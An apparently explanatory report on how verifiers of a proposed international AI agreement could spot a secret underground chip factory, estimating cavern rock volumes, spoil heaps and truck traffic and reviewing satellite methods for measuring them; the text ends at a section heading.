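# Excavation and Construction Signs of an Underground Chip Factory

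## Why a verifier would look for underground chip factories

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning before a saw cuts it into separate chips. The chipmaking tools stand in a cleanroom, a dust-controlled floor whose area is the usual measure of a fab's size. Below the cleanroom is the subfab, one or more levels that hold pumps, pipes, power equipment and chemical supply. A pilot line is a small fab for development or limited production.

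What counts as a single fab depends partly on the definition. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, runs two buildings joined by a bridge, and an automated overhead track carries wafers between them. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, considers the pair one continuous cleanroom and effectively one fab, but the buildings are separate under US trade rules.

Fabs are normally built above ground, where they are easy to spot. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* reports that the Financial Times used satellite images to track the rapid growth of three chip plants in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen. The Chinese technology company Huawei was the main force behind the plants. A state that had promised to declare all its advanced fabs, but wanted to build another in secret, would therefore have a reason to build it underground.

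### What an agreement would monitor

No such promise exists yet, but there are drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest AI training runs and gather nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. Under its article on chip production, monitoring would begin at the fab and continue through testing, packaging and installation. A plant whose output the coalition cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's governing council could also cap yearly production to keep any member from building up a large stock and then withdrawing.

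Starting with the fabs makes sense because so few make advanced chips, and watching a few plants is much less work than finding chips after they have been dispersed. According to the same draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

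A single undeclared fab could do so much damage because it can keep replacing old chips. Scher and colleagues point out that an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many, so they would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. In a hypothetical case where chips last four years, a secret hoard of 100,000 is worthless after four years, but a secret fab that makes 25,000 a year keeps the stock at 100,000 for as long as it runs. The halt that Scher and colleagues imagine could last decades.

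At first, hoarding chips is an easier way to cheat than building a hidden chip factory, or fab. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, were smuggled into China through 2025, which required no excavation. But a hoard matters less over time if no new chips are added. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that if all new chips go into monitored facilities, the verifier (the state or international body that checks whether members keep the agreement) has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. A hidden fab would keep adding unmonitored chips, so the verifier would have to search again every year.

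*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists three ways a state could make AI chips in secret. It could under-report the output of a declared chip factory (fab), hide extra machines inside a declared fab, or run an undeclared fab. To detect an undeclared fab, the paper suggests that a verifier use its own satellites and other sensors to look for signs of construction, monitor what fab suppliers sell and to whom, and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Only the first check works without help from the suspected state or the companies that supply it. Excavation evidence is part of that first check. It would be one of several lines of evidence, since an underground fab still needs a supply of machines, wafers and chemicals.

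### Hidden fabs and hidden data centres

Recent literature on AI verification covers hidden data centres, where chips run, more than hidden fabs, and findings about one do not necessarily hold for the other.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips. They judge that building a chip supply chain covertly would be very difficult, and that tracking critical parts such as EUV machines could probably prevent secret production for years. They also rate satellite detection of fab construction as highly feasible and available within a year. Their main reservation is that much more capable AI systems might find new ways to make advanced chips that bypass the monitored supply chain.

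Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. Their argument weakens as better algorithms lower the threshold, the amount of computing power that a violation requires. At some point a smaller and simpler fab would be enough, perhaps something closer to a pilot line. Even then, they argue, the fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centres a verifier must detect at the same threshold.

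This is plausible, but neither work gives a floor area for the secret fab or the volume of rock that would have to be excavated to house it. Whether a fab inside a mountain would be "too large to hide" depends on those numbers.

Scher and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about data centres, and think secret ones would probably be too easy to build for a verifier to rely on finding them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably pick out facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mostly by their cooling equipment, and that detection falls off sharply below that. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis and assumes no one is trying to hide. They would not rule out actively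 concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

This literature discusses underground sites only as places for data centres. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical sensing, which intelligence agencies already use to detect underground construction, as a way to make secret underground data centres less likely, but they note that it may not distinguish a data centre from any other excavation. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) find the seabed a comparatively unlikely hiding place, largely because big training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They write that repairs would be far easier in a mine or an excavated cavity, and that the builder could disguise the construction as civil works or mining.

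The point about disguise also applies to fabs, because it concerns the digging, and a tunnel entrance looks much the same whatever the builder plans to install behind it. The power and cooling thresholds don't apply, since they describe racks of running chips.

### Two expectations about a large dig

People who think about this tend to start from one of two intuitions, and both have something going for them.

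One reason to look is that nobody can hide an excavation large enough for a fab. A fab is a big building with tall service levels, so building one underground means removing a lot of rock. Trucks have to carry that rock away by road over a long period, while satellites pass overhead repeatedly. Analysts have tracked hidden projects from their surroundings before. When Iran was building a centrifuge assembly hall deep inside a mountain near Natanz, satellites could not see the hall, so analysts at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, tracked the construction workers at the site instead. In 2021 they estimated that the hall was 18 to 24 months from completion (Defense One, 2021). But they already knew where to look, because the site was just south of one of the most closely watched nuclear plants in the world, and a secret fab might not be near a site like that.

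The other intuition is that states regularly dig large holes and outsiders often cannot tell what they are for. Mines, hydropower stations, road tunnels, storage caverns and military bases all produce portals and heaps of rock. On this view, the verifier sees the excavation but mistakes it for another kind of project.

Both sides can cite the nuclear record, which Baker reviews. The older system of international nuclear safeguards was designed around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure, though a secret that held would not appear in the record. Baker also looked at the four states where inspectors came to investigate undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, they learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies' tips, and in Iraq they had special powers after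 the Gulf War. Governments did find large secret sites, but the record does not show inspectors finding them by spotting earthworks on their own.

The two intuitions could both be right, because the first is about whether the verifier notices the dig and the second is about whether the verifier can recognise a fab in it. If both are right, the verifier could use excavation evidence to list suspicious sites but would need other evidence to establish what is inside them. Such a list is useful if it leads to inspections, which depends on how much evidence is needed to justify one. The bar has been high in the nuclear case, where Baker finds that special inspections under the standard safeguards agreements are widely considered appropriate only once there is already credible evidence of a violation. An analyst who could show that a hole is the right size for a fab and the wrong shape for a mine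 would be in a much better position than one who could show only that someone is digging.

### The vocabulary of excavation

Crews enter a mountain through a portal, the surface entrance to a tunnel together with the works around it. In hard rock they often advance by drill and blast, which means drilling holes in the rock face, setting off charges in them, hauling away the broken rock and starting again. An adit is a secondary horizontal tunnel used for access, ventilation or removing rock. A chip factory would need at least one cavern, a large underground room wider and higher than a tunnel. The overburden is the rock and soil above the cavern.

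Spoil is the broken rock and earth that comes out. It takes up more room than it did inside the mountain, because the fragments no longer fit together. Engineers therefore distinguish the in-place volume, which equals the space the digging creates, from the loose volume of the same rock once it lies in a pile. The ratio between them is the bulking factor:

bulking factor = loose volume ÷ in-place volume

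Suppose, for illustration, that excavated material takes up 1.5 times its original volume. A cavern of 200,000 cubic metres then yields 300,000 cubic metres of spoil. An analyst would measure the spoil heap and divide by 1.5 to get the volume of the cavern. Skipping the division would overstate that volume by half.

The main alternative to tunnelling is cut-and-cover, in which builders dig an open pit, build the structure inside it and then bury it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls this the normal way to build large underground facilities, in an account of how satellite images helped analysts judge that a suspected site in Myanmar was unlikely to be a secret centrifuge plant. The building's whole footprint is visible while the pit is open. Builders then cover the structure with some of the excavated earth, so the remaining heap is smaller than one would expect from the size of the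 pit.

### What can be seen from above

Optical satellite images are ordinary photographs that show portals, roads, vehicles and fresh rock, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Satellite radar sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, but its images take more skill to read. Analysts can use the two together. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, from Observatorio Global UDLAP, describes analysts using both in 2026 to follow the removal of spoil and the hardening of tunnel entrances at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel site in Iran.

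An elevation model is a map of surface heights, often made from overlapping satellite images. Subtracting an older model from a newer one gives the volume of material added or removed, so analysts can measure in cubic metres what an ordinary image shows only as a grey patch on a hillside. InSAR, a radar technique, compares successive satellite passes to detect small movements of the ground.

These methods detect construction while it is under way but can't see inside the mountain, so they can miss work that is already finished. Teague and colleagues make the same point about undersea cables, where monitors would have nothing to notice if installation was complete before verification began. Spoil heaps can still reveal earlier digging, since they tend to stay where they are and older images may show the hillside without them. Even so, a cavern that predates the agreement is harder to detect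 than a new one.

For an analyst with these tools and a suspicious hillside, the questions come in roughly this order:

1. How much rock would a fab displace, including the subfab and the access tunnels?
2. How much spoil has come out of this mountain, and where did it go?
3. How long would a dig of that size take, and how many chances would satellites have to catch it?
4. Do the portals, the support works and any movement of the ground fit a fab, or do they fit something else better?
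5. Do these methods give the right answer at underground sites in Iran and North Korea that analysts have already studied?
6. Could they tell a fab from a large military complex, such as China's underground missile bases?
7. Could the state have skipped the digging by moving into a mine or tunnel that was already there?

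## Estimating the rock volume of a fab cavern

There seems to be no published figure for the rock volume of an underground fab, but a rough one is not hard to get, because chipmakers announce the areas of their cleanrooms and a few documents give heights. The estimate here takes for granted that an underground fab could work, and asks only how big the hole would be. It uses one formula:

in-place volume = cleanroom area × total height × (1 + share for support space)

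Area times height gives the volume of a box that holds the cleanroom and the service levels directly above and below it. The last term adds the volume excavated outside that box, as a fraction of the box's volume. This includes utility halls, access tunnels and the extra rock removed to fit a concrete lining. With a 10,000 m² cleanroom, a height of 20 metres and a support share of 0.5, the total volume is 10,000 × 20 × 1.5, or 300,000 cubic metres.

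### Three sizes of cleanroom

NanoFab Reflection, a research fab in Albany, New York, serves as the pilot line. According to Lab Design News' *Anchoring NY’s $10B Plan*, it has a 50,000-square-foot (about 4,600 m²) cleanroom in a four-storey building.

The middle case is a fab in Dresden with a 22,000 m² cleanroom. Exyte, the engineering company that built it, lists power chips, analog circuits and microelectronics for AI among the fab's products. The fab isn't a leading-edge processor plant, so it serves here only as an example of size.

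The large case is one phase of Fab 18, TSMC's plant in southern Taiwan for its 5 and 3 nanometre processes. TSMC (2022) says each of the eight phases has a cleanroom of 58,000 m², about double that of a standard logic fab (logic chips are processors, as opposed to memory). A standard cleanroom would then be about 29,000 m². The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* gives a similar figure for an economically viable logic operation, roughly 300,000 square feet, or 28,000 m².

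Below the smallest economical size, each wafer costs too much for a company that has to compete. A state that wants chips for a secret programme does not need to make a profit, so the estimate includes the pilot line.

### How tall the stack is

Intel's *What does it take to build a fab?* describes a building 70 feet (21 metres) tall with four levels, three of which support the cleanroom. The utility level, at the bottom, holds electrical panels, chillers and the largest pipes. The clean subfab is above it, followed by the cleanroom. The top level contains fans and filters that push clean air down through the cleanroom ceiling. Intel calls the top level the tallest but does not give the height of each level.

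The usual cleanroom ceiling height is 15 feet (4.6 metres), according to Lab Design News. If Intel's building follows that norm, about 17 of its 21 metres go to service levels, floors and roof. In an underground fab with the same layout, most of the rock would be excavated to make room for air, pipes and pumps.

The ceiling at NanoFab Reflection is 22 feet (6.7 metres). The designers raised it to fit a High NA EUV scanner and the overhead crane needed to install and service it. The scanner, ASML's newest machine for printing chip patterns, is the size of a double-decker bus and weighs about 200 tons. With that ceiling, Intel's stack would be about 23.5 metres tall, so even the largest tool in the industry changes the height by only about a tenth.

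The layout has a bigger effect. The Dresden site was too cramped for the usual ring of utility buildings, so Exyte put most of the technical plant below ground. The shafts that carry gases and chemicals through the building are about 45 metres high. Multiplying the cleanroom's floor area by 45 metres and then adding a separate utility hall would count some of the same space twice.

Arizona State University's *Semiconductor Cleanroom Design Guidelines* (2023) describe the opposite approach, a one-level layout with support equipment in service corridors beside the tools. This layout needs less height but more floor area. Micron, the American memory-chip company, is building a two-storey fab in Singapore for an eventual 700,000 square feet (65,000 m²) of cleanroom. If each storey has its own service levels, a two-storey fab is about twice as tall as a single-storey fab with the same cleanroom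 area and has half the footprint, so its volume is about the same.

A height of 20 metres is a fair middle value. The range below uses assumed heights of 15 metres for a compact design and 30 metres for one that puts more of its equipment under the cleanroom.

### Utility halls, tunnels and lining

A fab also depends on buildings outside the stack. TSMC is modelling its Arizona fabs on Fab 18. The *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC AZ* (2024), from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the chip subsidy programme, lists a central utility plant, a water treatment centre, and electrical and chemical buildings around the Arizona fabs. The utility plant's large machines vibrate, so engineers have to keep them separate from the cleanroom, as Cheshire and Brown (2024) explain in *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design*. In a mountain, that probably means separate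 halls, unless the builder leaves some of the equipment on the surface, where satellites can see it.

The amount of utility space varies a great deal between fabs:

- The Dresden fab has a utility building of 40,000 m², or 1.8 m² of utility floor for each square metre of cleanroom.
- Andersen Construction's *Hewlett-Packard Building 2 Fast Fab* describes a small fab in Oregon with a 27,000-square-foot cleanroom and a 54,200-square-foot energy centre, a ratio of 2.
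- Micron's new fab in Boise, Idaho, has a ratio of only 0.75. ENR's *Pulse* (2023), a column of construction news, gives it a 600,000-square-foot cleanroom and a 450,000-square-foot utility building.
- Stantec's *Building 39 Central Utility Plant Building 51X* describes a 58,000-square-foot utility plant for a research fab. It appears to be the same site as in JE Dunn's *Semiconductor Client Fab Cleanroom Expansion CUP Upgrades*, where the cleanroom grew from 54,000 to 108,000 square feet. The ratio would then be about 0.5.

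To convert floor area into volume, we assume that utility floors are 6 metres high. Relative to a 20-metre stack, the utility halls then add between 0.16 and 0.6 to the support share.

Access tunnels for a large fab are only slightly larger than those for a small one, so they add proportionally more to the rock volume of a small fab. Digging one kilometre of tunnel, 6 metres wide and 6 metres high, removes 36,000 cubic metres of rock. That equals 39 percent of the volume of the pilot line's main stack, but only 3 percent of the volume of the stack for a Fab 18 phase.

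Moving chipmaking tools underground doesn't require a passage larger than a road tunnel. Lab Design News reports that the High NA scanner ships in 250 crates, packed into 43 containers on 20 trucks. Arizona State University specifies that doors for moving tools into a cleanroom be 10 feet wide and 11 feet high, about 3 by 3.4 metres. An analyst therefore can't expect an oversized entrance to reveal that a site contains a bus-sized machine.

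Half a metre of concrete on the walls and roof of a hall 30 metres wide and 20 metres high adds another 6 percent. Caverns also have arched roofs. An arch rising 6 metres above such a hall adds about 20 percent, although fans and ducts from the top level could fill some of that space.

Without the arch, these pieces add up to a share of about 0.3 for a Fab 18 phase, 0.7 for the Dresden fab, and 0.6 to 1 for the pilot line. The table uses 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

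| Case | Cleanroom | Main stack only, 20 m | Low: 15 m, share 0.25 | Middle: 20 m, share 0.5 | High: 30 m, share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot line | 4,600 m² | 0.09 million m³ | 0.09 million m³ | 0.14 million m³ | 0.28 million m³ |
| Dresden size | 22,000 m² | 0.44 million m³ | 0.41 million m³ | 0.66 million m³ | 1.3 million m³ |
| One Fab 18 phase | 58,000 m² | 1.2 million m³ | 1.1 million m³ | 1.7 million m³ | 3.5 million m³ |

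All of these are in-place volumes, and the spoil heap outside would be larger.

The size of the cleanroom affects the volume much more than the other inputs do. Going from the pilot line to a Fab 18 phase multiplies the volume by more than twelve, while going from the low to the high assumptions multiplies it by about three. The middle column is probably too low for the pilot line, because the pilot line's tunnels are large relative to the rest. A height of 20 metres and a share of 1 would give 0.19 million cubic metres.

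An analyst would often use the formula in reverse to estimate cleanroom area from the volume of rock removed. Removing 300,000 cubic metres would leave room for a cleanroom of 10,000 m² under the middle assumptions, 5,000 m² under the high ones and 16,000 m² under the low ones. The range is wide, but even its upper end is too small for a Fab 18 phase.

### Checking against total floor area

The total floor area of real fabs offers a partly independent check on the support share. Four levels of equal size in a 20-metre stack are 5 metres high each, and together they provide 4 m² of floor for every square metre of cleanroom. Any floor beyond that is support space. If all floors are about 5 metres high, then:

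implied support share = (total floor area ÷ cleanroom area) ÷ 4 − 1

TSMC (2018) planned 950,000 m² of total floor and just over 160,000 m² of cleanroom for the first three phases of Fab 18. The ratio of total floor to cleanroom is 5.9, and the implied share is 0.48. *300mm Wafer Fab Contamination Control*, a set of engineering slides by Jamison from about 2003, gives an older rule of thumb that a typical fab has a million square feet of floor and 100,000 to 150,000 square feet of cleanroom.

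| Fab | Floor per m² of cleanroom | Implied support share |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden, fab and utility building | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Fab 18, phases 1–3 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| NanoFab Reflection | 6.2 | 0.55 |
| Boise, fab and utility building | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Typical fab of about 2003 | 6.7–10 | 0.7–1.5 |

The three fabs in the estimate come out close to the middle assumption of 0.5, but Boise does not, because its cleanroom fills only half of its own level. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment Micron Boise* gives the building a footprint of 1.2 million square feet, including 600,000 square feet of cleanroom. The U.S. Department of Commerce gives the same proportions for each fab Micron plans in New York. A buried copy of the Boise fab would require excavating nearly 50% more rock than the middle assumptions suggest.

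The check has errors in both directions. Floor areas leave out tunnels and lining, but they can include offices, changing rooms and storage that a builder could put outside the mountain. Together, the figures make a share of 0.5 reasonable and a share of 1 quite possible.

According to Intel, contractors typically dig up more than 2 million cubic yards (about 1.5 million cubic metres) of soil and rock for a pair of leading-edge fabs on the surface, each with at least 250,000 square feet. If all of that area is cleanroom, the middle assumptions give 1.4 million cubic metres for burying the pair, so the volume alone would not be unusual for a chip project. However, the builder of a surface fab reuses the material on the site, whereas rock from a cavern has to go somewhere outside the mountain.

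### Why a wide cleanroom becomes several halls

Surface fabs are very wide. Construction Owners' *Micron's Boise Megaproject Accelerates as First Chip Fab Nears Equipment Installation* gives the length of the Boise building as more than a third of a mile, or about 540 metres. Its footprint is 111,000 m², so it would be about 200 metres wide if it were rectangular. Rows of columns hold up its floors and roof.

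A cavern has to stay standing while crews are still digging it. Before excavation, the rock in its place carries the weight of the rock above. Once crews remove it, that load shifts sideways around the opening and down into the walls, as in a stone arch. Nearly all rock has natural cracks, and a wider roof crosses more of them, so larger blocks can come loose and the steel bolts that pin the roof together have to reach deeper. Beyond a certain width, which depends on rock quality, the support costs too much or the roof fails.

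The caverns that house turbines at hydroelectric plants are commonly 20 to 35 metres wide. Much wider caverns are possible but rare. The Olympic hall at Gjøvik in Norway, an ice hockey arena for the 1994 Winter Games, is about 61 metres wide, 91 metres long and 25 metres high. It is less than a third as wide as the Boise fab.

A builder who wanted a large cleanroom would therefore have to split it into parallel halls and leave thick walls of rock, called pillars, standing between them. Assume halls 30 metres wide, with pillars of the same width:

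- The pilot line fits in one hall about 155 metres long.
- The Dresden cleanroom needs about 730 metres of hall, for example four halls of 183 metres. With the pillars, the complex is 210 metres across.
- One Fab 18 phase needs about 1,930 metres of hall, for example eight halls of 240 metres. The complex is then 450 metres across and lies under almost 11 hectares of mountain, though its cleanroom covers less than 6.

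Pillars add nothing to the excavated volume because they are left in place, and the passages through them add little. Digging a passage 6 metres wide and 6 metres high through a 30-metre pillar removes about 1,100 cubic metres of rock, so twenty of them would add less than 2 percent to the stack of a Fab 18 phase. With pillars, the larger fab spreads under more of the mountain and probably needs more tunnels to reach it.

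A fab would probably still work if it were divided among long, narrow halls, although wafers would flow through it less efficiently. Fab designers already accept some division. SMIC moves wafers between two buildings on an overhead track. Intel divides its fabs into two sides and gives the side that prints circuit patterns an extra-thick floor to reduce vibration. Arizona State University also prefers to put printing tools in their own bays. The engineers of NanoFab Reflection split the complex into three separate structures to keep vibration from passing between them.

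### Mined caverns and open pits

Cut-and-cover avoids the limit on width because the builder can put up columns in an open pit before the roof carries any load. The cleanroom can then be a single room, as in a surface fab. The Dresden project comes closest to this among the three cases, although its production floors are above ground. Its lowest levels hold chiller plants, electrical equipment, water storage and wastewater treatment. An assistant project director at Exyte said the company had not seen underground works on this scale in Europe before.

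For a pit, the formula gives the volume left over after backfilling, and the crew may dig out much more than that. The 22,000 m² cleanroom, for example, could sit in a pit whose floor measures 110 by 200 metres, with a 20-metre stack at the bottom and 5 metres of earth on top. If the sides are vertical, the crew digs out 550,000 cubic metres and puts 110,000 back. If the sides slope at 45 degrees, which is more stable, the crew digs out about 765,000 and puts back 325,000. Either way, 440,000 cubic metres are left over, which is the volume of the stack.

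An analyst can estimate floor area more easily from an open pit than from a mined cavern, because the pit's visible footprint gives the area directly. For a cavern, the analyst has only a volume and must guess the heights and support space to work back to an area.

A mined cavern can have a hundred metres or more of overburden, while a pit has only the few metres of cover that its roof can carry. A state that worried mainly about bombs would therefore prefer to mine into a mountain and accept narrower halls.

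### How many wafers a cavern could produce

To interpret the volume of rock, a verifier needs some idea of what the fab could make. TSMC expected the first three phases of Fab 18 to produce more than a million wafers a year from just over 160,000 m² of cleanroom, or about six wafers per square metre a year. It planned those phases for its 5-nanometre process. Nvidia's H100 is made with a process from the same family, so this ratio is a suitable yardstick for AI chips.

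At six wafers per square metre per year, a Fab 18 phase makes about 350,000 wafers a year, a Dresden-sized fab about 130,000, and the pilot line about 28,000. The pilot line's real output would be lower, perhaps much lower.

The main reason is that machines come in whole units. A process with hundreds of steps needs at least one of every kind of machine, including those that each wafer visits only once or twice. A large fab can buy ten of the busiest machine and two of a less-used one, and keep them all busy. In a small line, many machines stand idle most of the day, and when the only machine of its kind breaks down, the wafers that need it have to wait.

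The U.S. Department of Commerce reports that the utilization of expensive equipment rises with cleanroom size. Micron estimated that its utilization rate would be about 6.7 percent lower with two fabs in New York than with four. Both options are enormous plants, with 56,000 m² of cleanroom per fab. The loss at a pilot line is surely greater, but there seems to be no published measurement of it. Research lines also lose time to experiments and recipe changes.

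Output per square metre also depends on what the fab makes. Jamison puts the output of a large fab of about 2003 at up to 40,000 wafers a month. Even with the larger of his two cleanroom sizes, that is about 34 wafers per square metre a year, more than five times the figure for Fab 18. The wafers were the same size, but the chips were far simpler. As circuits shrink, each wafer needs more steps and more machines, and the number of wafers per square foot falls, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Micron's plan for memory chips in New York works out at about 12 wafers per square metre a year by 2045. A secret fab that used an older process could make more wafers in the same cavern, though each chip would do less.

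### Why the smallest cavern may matter most

A wafer holds about 60 AI chips the size of an H100. If half of them work, the pilot line's upper bound of 28,000 wafers a year would yield 840,000 working chips. Even a tenth of that output would be 84,000 chips a year.

That is a lot by the standards of the agreements under discussion, and more than three times the 25,000 chips a year in the earlier example of a secret fab. At 30 working chips per wafer, 25,000 chips take about 830 wafers. At Fab 18's output per square metre, 140 m² of cleanroom, roughly half a tennis court, could process that many in a year. No real fab could be that small, because one of each necessary machine would not fit. The minimum size of a secret fab therefore depends much more on the set of tools than on the number of chips the state wants.

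Intel puts more than 1,200 tools in a fab of at least 250,000 square feet, or about 19 m² per tool. At that density the pilot line would hold around 240 tools. It is unclear whether 240 are enough for a complete advanced process, and there is some reason to doubt it. NanoFab Reflection connects to an older fab next door that has its own EUV scanner, and the small Hewlett-Packard fab in Oregon also stood beside a large working one, so neither shows that a cleanroom of this size can run such a process on its own.

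The estimate may also leave out memory production. AI chips need a lot of memory, and a state that could not buy or divert memory chips would have to excavate space to make them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, a typical memory operation has twice the cleanroom space of a logic operation.

Doubling the pilot line to 9,300 m² to allow for a fuller set of tools raises the middle estimate to 0.28 million cubic metres, still only a sixth of what a Fab 18 phase would take. States also dig caverns of this size for ordinary reasons. The floor of the Gjøvik ice hockey hall covers about 5,500 m², so the pilot line's original cleanroom would fit inside it, and the hall is tall enough for the 20-metre stack.

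The argument that a fab is too big to hide works well for a commercial plant, where the builder has to get rid of one to three million cubic metres of rock, but is much weaker for a pilot line. To catch a pilot line, a verifier would have to investigate digs of 100,000 to 300,000 cubic metres, and would find many more innocent projects at that size.

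## Measuring the spoil and finding where it went

Rock expands when crews break it up, and stronger rock expands more. *Bulking of soils & rocks classification descriptions* (Entwisle, Lee and Lawley, 2015), part of a British Geological Survey user guide, gives an increase of 50 to 65 percent for medium-strong rock and above 65 percent for strong rock. Loose sand and gravel expand by 5 to 20 percent.

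The bulking factor is imprecise even when the analyst knows the type of rock. In the published figures that Entwisle and colleagues collect, granite expands by 50 to 86 percent and slate by 29 to 90 percent. Part of the spread probably comes from how finely the rock breaks. *Bulking Factors for Expansion of Common Rock Materials*, a table from the Australasian mining institute AusIMM, lists granite at 2.72 tonnes per cubic metre in the ground and 1.55 after excavation, a factor of about 1.75. A factor of 1.5 is therefore at the low end for hard rock, and using it tends to underestimate the spoil from a cavern of known size and overestimate the size of a cavern from its spoil.

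### From cavern to truckloads

With a swell factor of 1.5, a million cubic metres in place becomes 1.5 million loose. If a dump truck carries 15 cubic metres, that is 100,000 loads. Over three years, that means 91 loads a day if the trucks run every day, or about 100 if they stop for a month each year. Each truck also returns empty, so someone living beside the road would see nearly 200 trucks pass each day.

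The table applies the same arithmetic to the middle estimates for a fab. The three years are only an assumption, chosen to make the cases comparable.

| Case | In place | Loose, factor 1.5 | Loose, factor 1.75 | Loads at 1.5 | Loads a day for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot line | 0.14 million m³ | 0.21 million m³ | 0.25 million m³ | 14,000 | 13 |
| Pilot line with double the cleanroom | 0.28 million m³ | 0.42 million m³ | 0.49 million m³ | 28,000 | 26 |
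| Dresden size | 0.66 million m³ | 0.99 million m³ | 1.2 million m³ | 66,000 | 60 |
| Round example | 1 million m³ | 1.5 million m³ | 1.75 million m³ | 100,000 | 91 |
| One Fab 18 phase | 1.7 million m³ | 2.6 million m³ | 3.0 million m³ | 170,000 | 155 |

Weight offers a check that doesn't depend on the bulking factor. A million cubic metres of solid granite weighs 2.72 million tonnes, and excavating it doesn't change that. At the density AusIMM gives for excavated granite, a 15-cubic-metre load weighs about 23 tonnes, so the total is roughly 117,000 loads.

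Hauling the spoil takes fewer trucks than these totals suggest. If a round trip takes two and a half hours and crews haul for ten hours a day, each truck makes four trips. The million-cubic-metre cavern then needs about 25 trucks, which would stand out on a mountain road. The pilot line needs four trucks to carry its 13 loads a day, which come to about 300 tonnes, roughly what a small quarry might send out.

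### Three ways to measure a pile

An analyst can measure the length and width of a pile directly on a satellite image. The height is harder to measure because the satellite looks almost straight down.

An analyst can work out the height of a spoil pile from its shadow. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, counts shadows among the basic features an image analyst works with, and gives the example of the St. Louis Arch, which is almost impossible to recognise from overhead without its shadow. On level ground, the height of a pile equals the horizontal distance from its crest to the tip of the shadow, multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 25 degrees, a crest 10 metres high throws a shadow that ends 21 metres away.

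This works only when the sun is low. A pile whose sides slope at 35 degrees casts no shadow past its own foot until the sun drops below 35 degrees. But low sun can also leave parts of a mountain site in shadow. *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2014), from 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, reports that two tunnel entrances at the site lay in deep shadow in a February image, as they do for much of the winter.

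Another way is to use the angle of repose, the steepest slope at which loose material stays in place. Koirala, Ellingsen and Woldaregay (2025), in *Validation of Dry Bulk Pile Volume Estimation Algorithm*, trace the outline of a pile and assume that its surface rises from the edge at this angle. The height at any point is then:

height = distance to the nearest edge × tangent of the angle of repose

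Adding up the heights over the whole outline gives the volume. For example, a spoil pile at the North Korean test site was about 100 metres long and 40 metres wide, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017). A ridge of that size on flat ground, with rounded ends and sides at 33 degrees, would hold roughly 21,000 cubic metres. The real pile was teardrop-shaped, so it would hold less on the same assumptions.

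Koirala and colleagues tested the method on small heaps of playground sand, which they photographed from a balcony. An error of one degree in the angle changed the volume by about 4 percent. An outline that enclosed 10 percent too much area made the volume about 15 percent too high, because a wider pile with the same slope is also taller. They then applied the method to a satellite image of four piles of silica sand at an Australian port and estimated 45,500 tonnes, 13.7 percent above the reference figure of 40,000. But the reference was roughly the most the site can store, and nobody had weighed the sand that day, so the true error is unknown.

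Blasted rock is coarser and more angular than sand and may form steeper piles. An analyst who assumed a slope of 35 degrees for a pile that stood at 40 would underestimate its volume by 17 percent.

The most direct method is to subtract one elevation model from another. Marí, de Franchis and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Stockpile Volume Monitoring using Multi-view Stereo from SkySat Imagery*, built surface models of a coal terminal at Richards Bay in South Africa for 43 dates in the first seven months of 2020. Each model came from overlapping satellite images taken a few seconds apart. Correcting small errors in the recorded camera positions reduced the disagreement between overlapping models of the same ground from a few metres to tens of centimetres.

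Their volumes, converted to weight, typically differed from the terminal's own stock records by less than 0.3 million tonnes. That is about 0.3 million cubic metres of coal, more than the pilot line's entire spoil pile. But the terminal covers 1.6 square kilometres, so the error averages less than 20 centimetres of height, and a smaller site should have a smaller error in cubic metres. Some of the difference may also be coal loaded onto ships between the satellite pass and the count on the ground. However, Marí and colleagues fitted the conversion from volume to weight to the terminal's records, so a constant percentage error in volume would not have shown up.

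Two shortcuts used to measure coal at a terminal don't carry over to spoil on a mountain. The first treats the ground under the coal as flat, which is reasonable at a terminal. The second discards heights below 3 metres as noise, so an analyst would need a lower cut-off to measure flattened spoil like that left by crews at Pickaxe Mountain in Iran.

### A test on Chinese railway spoil

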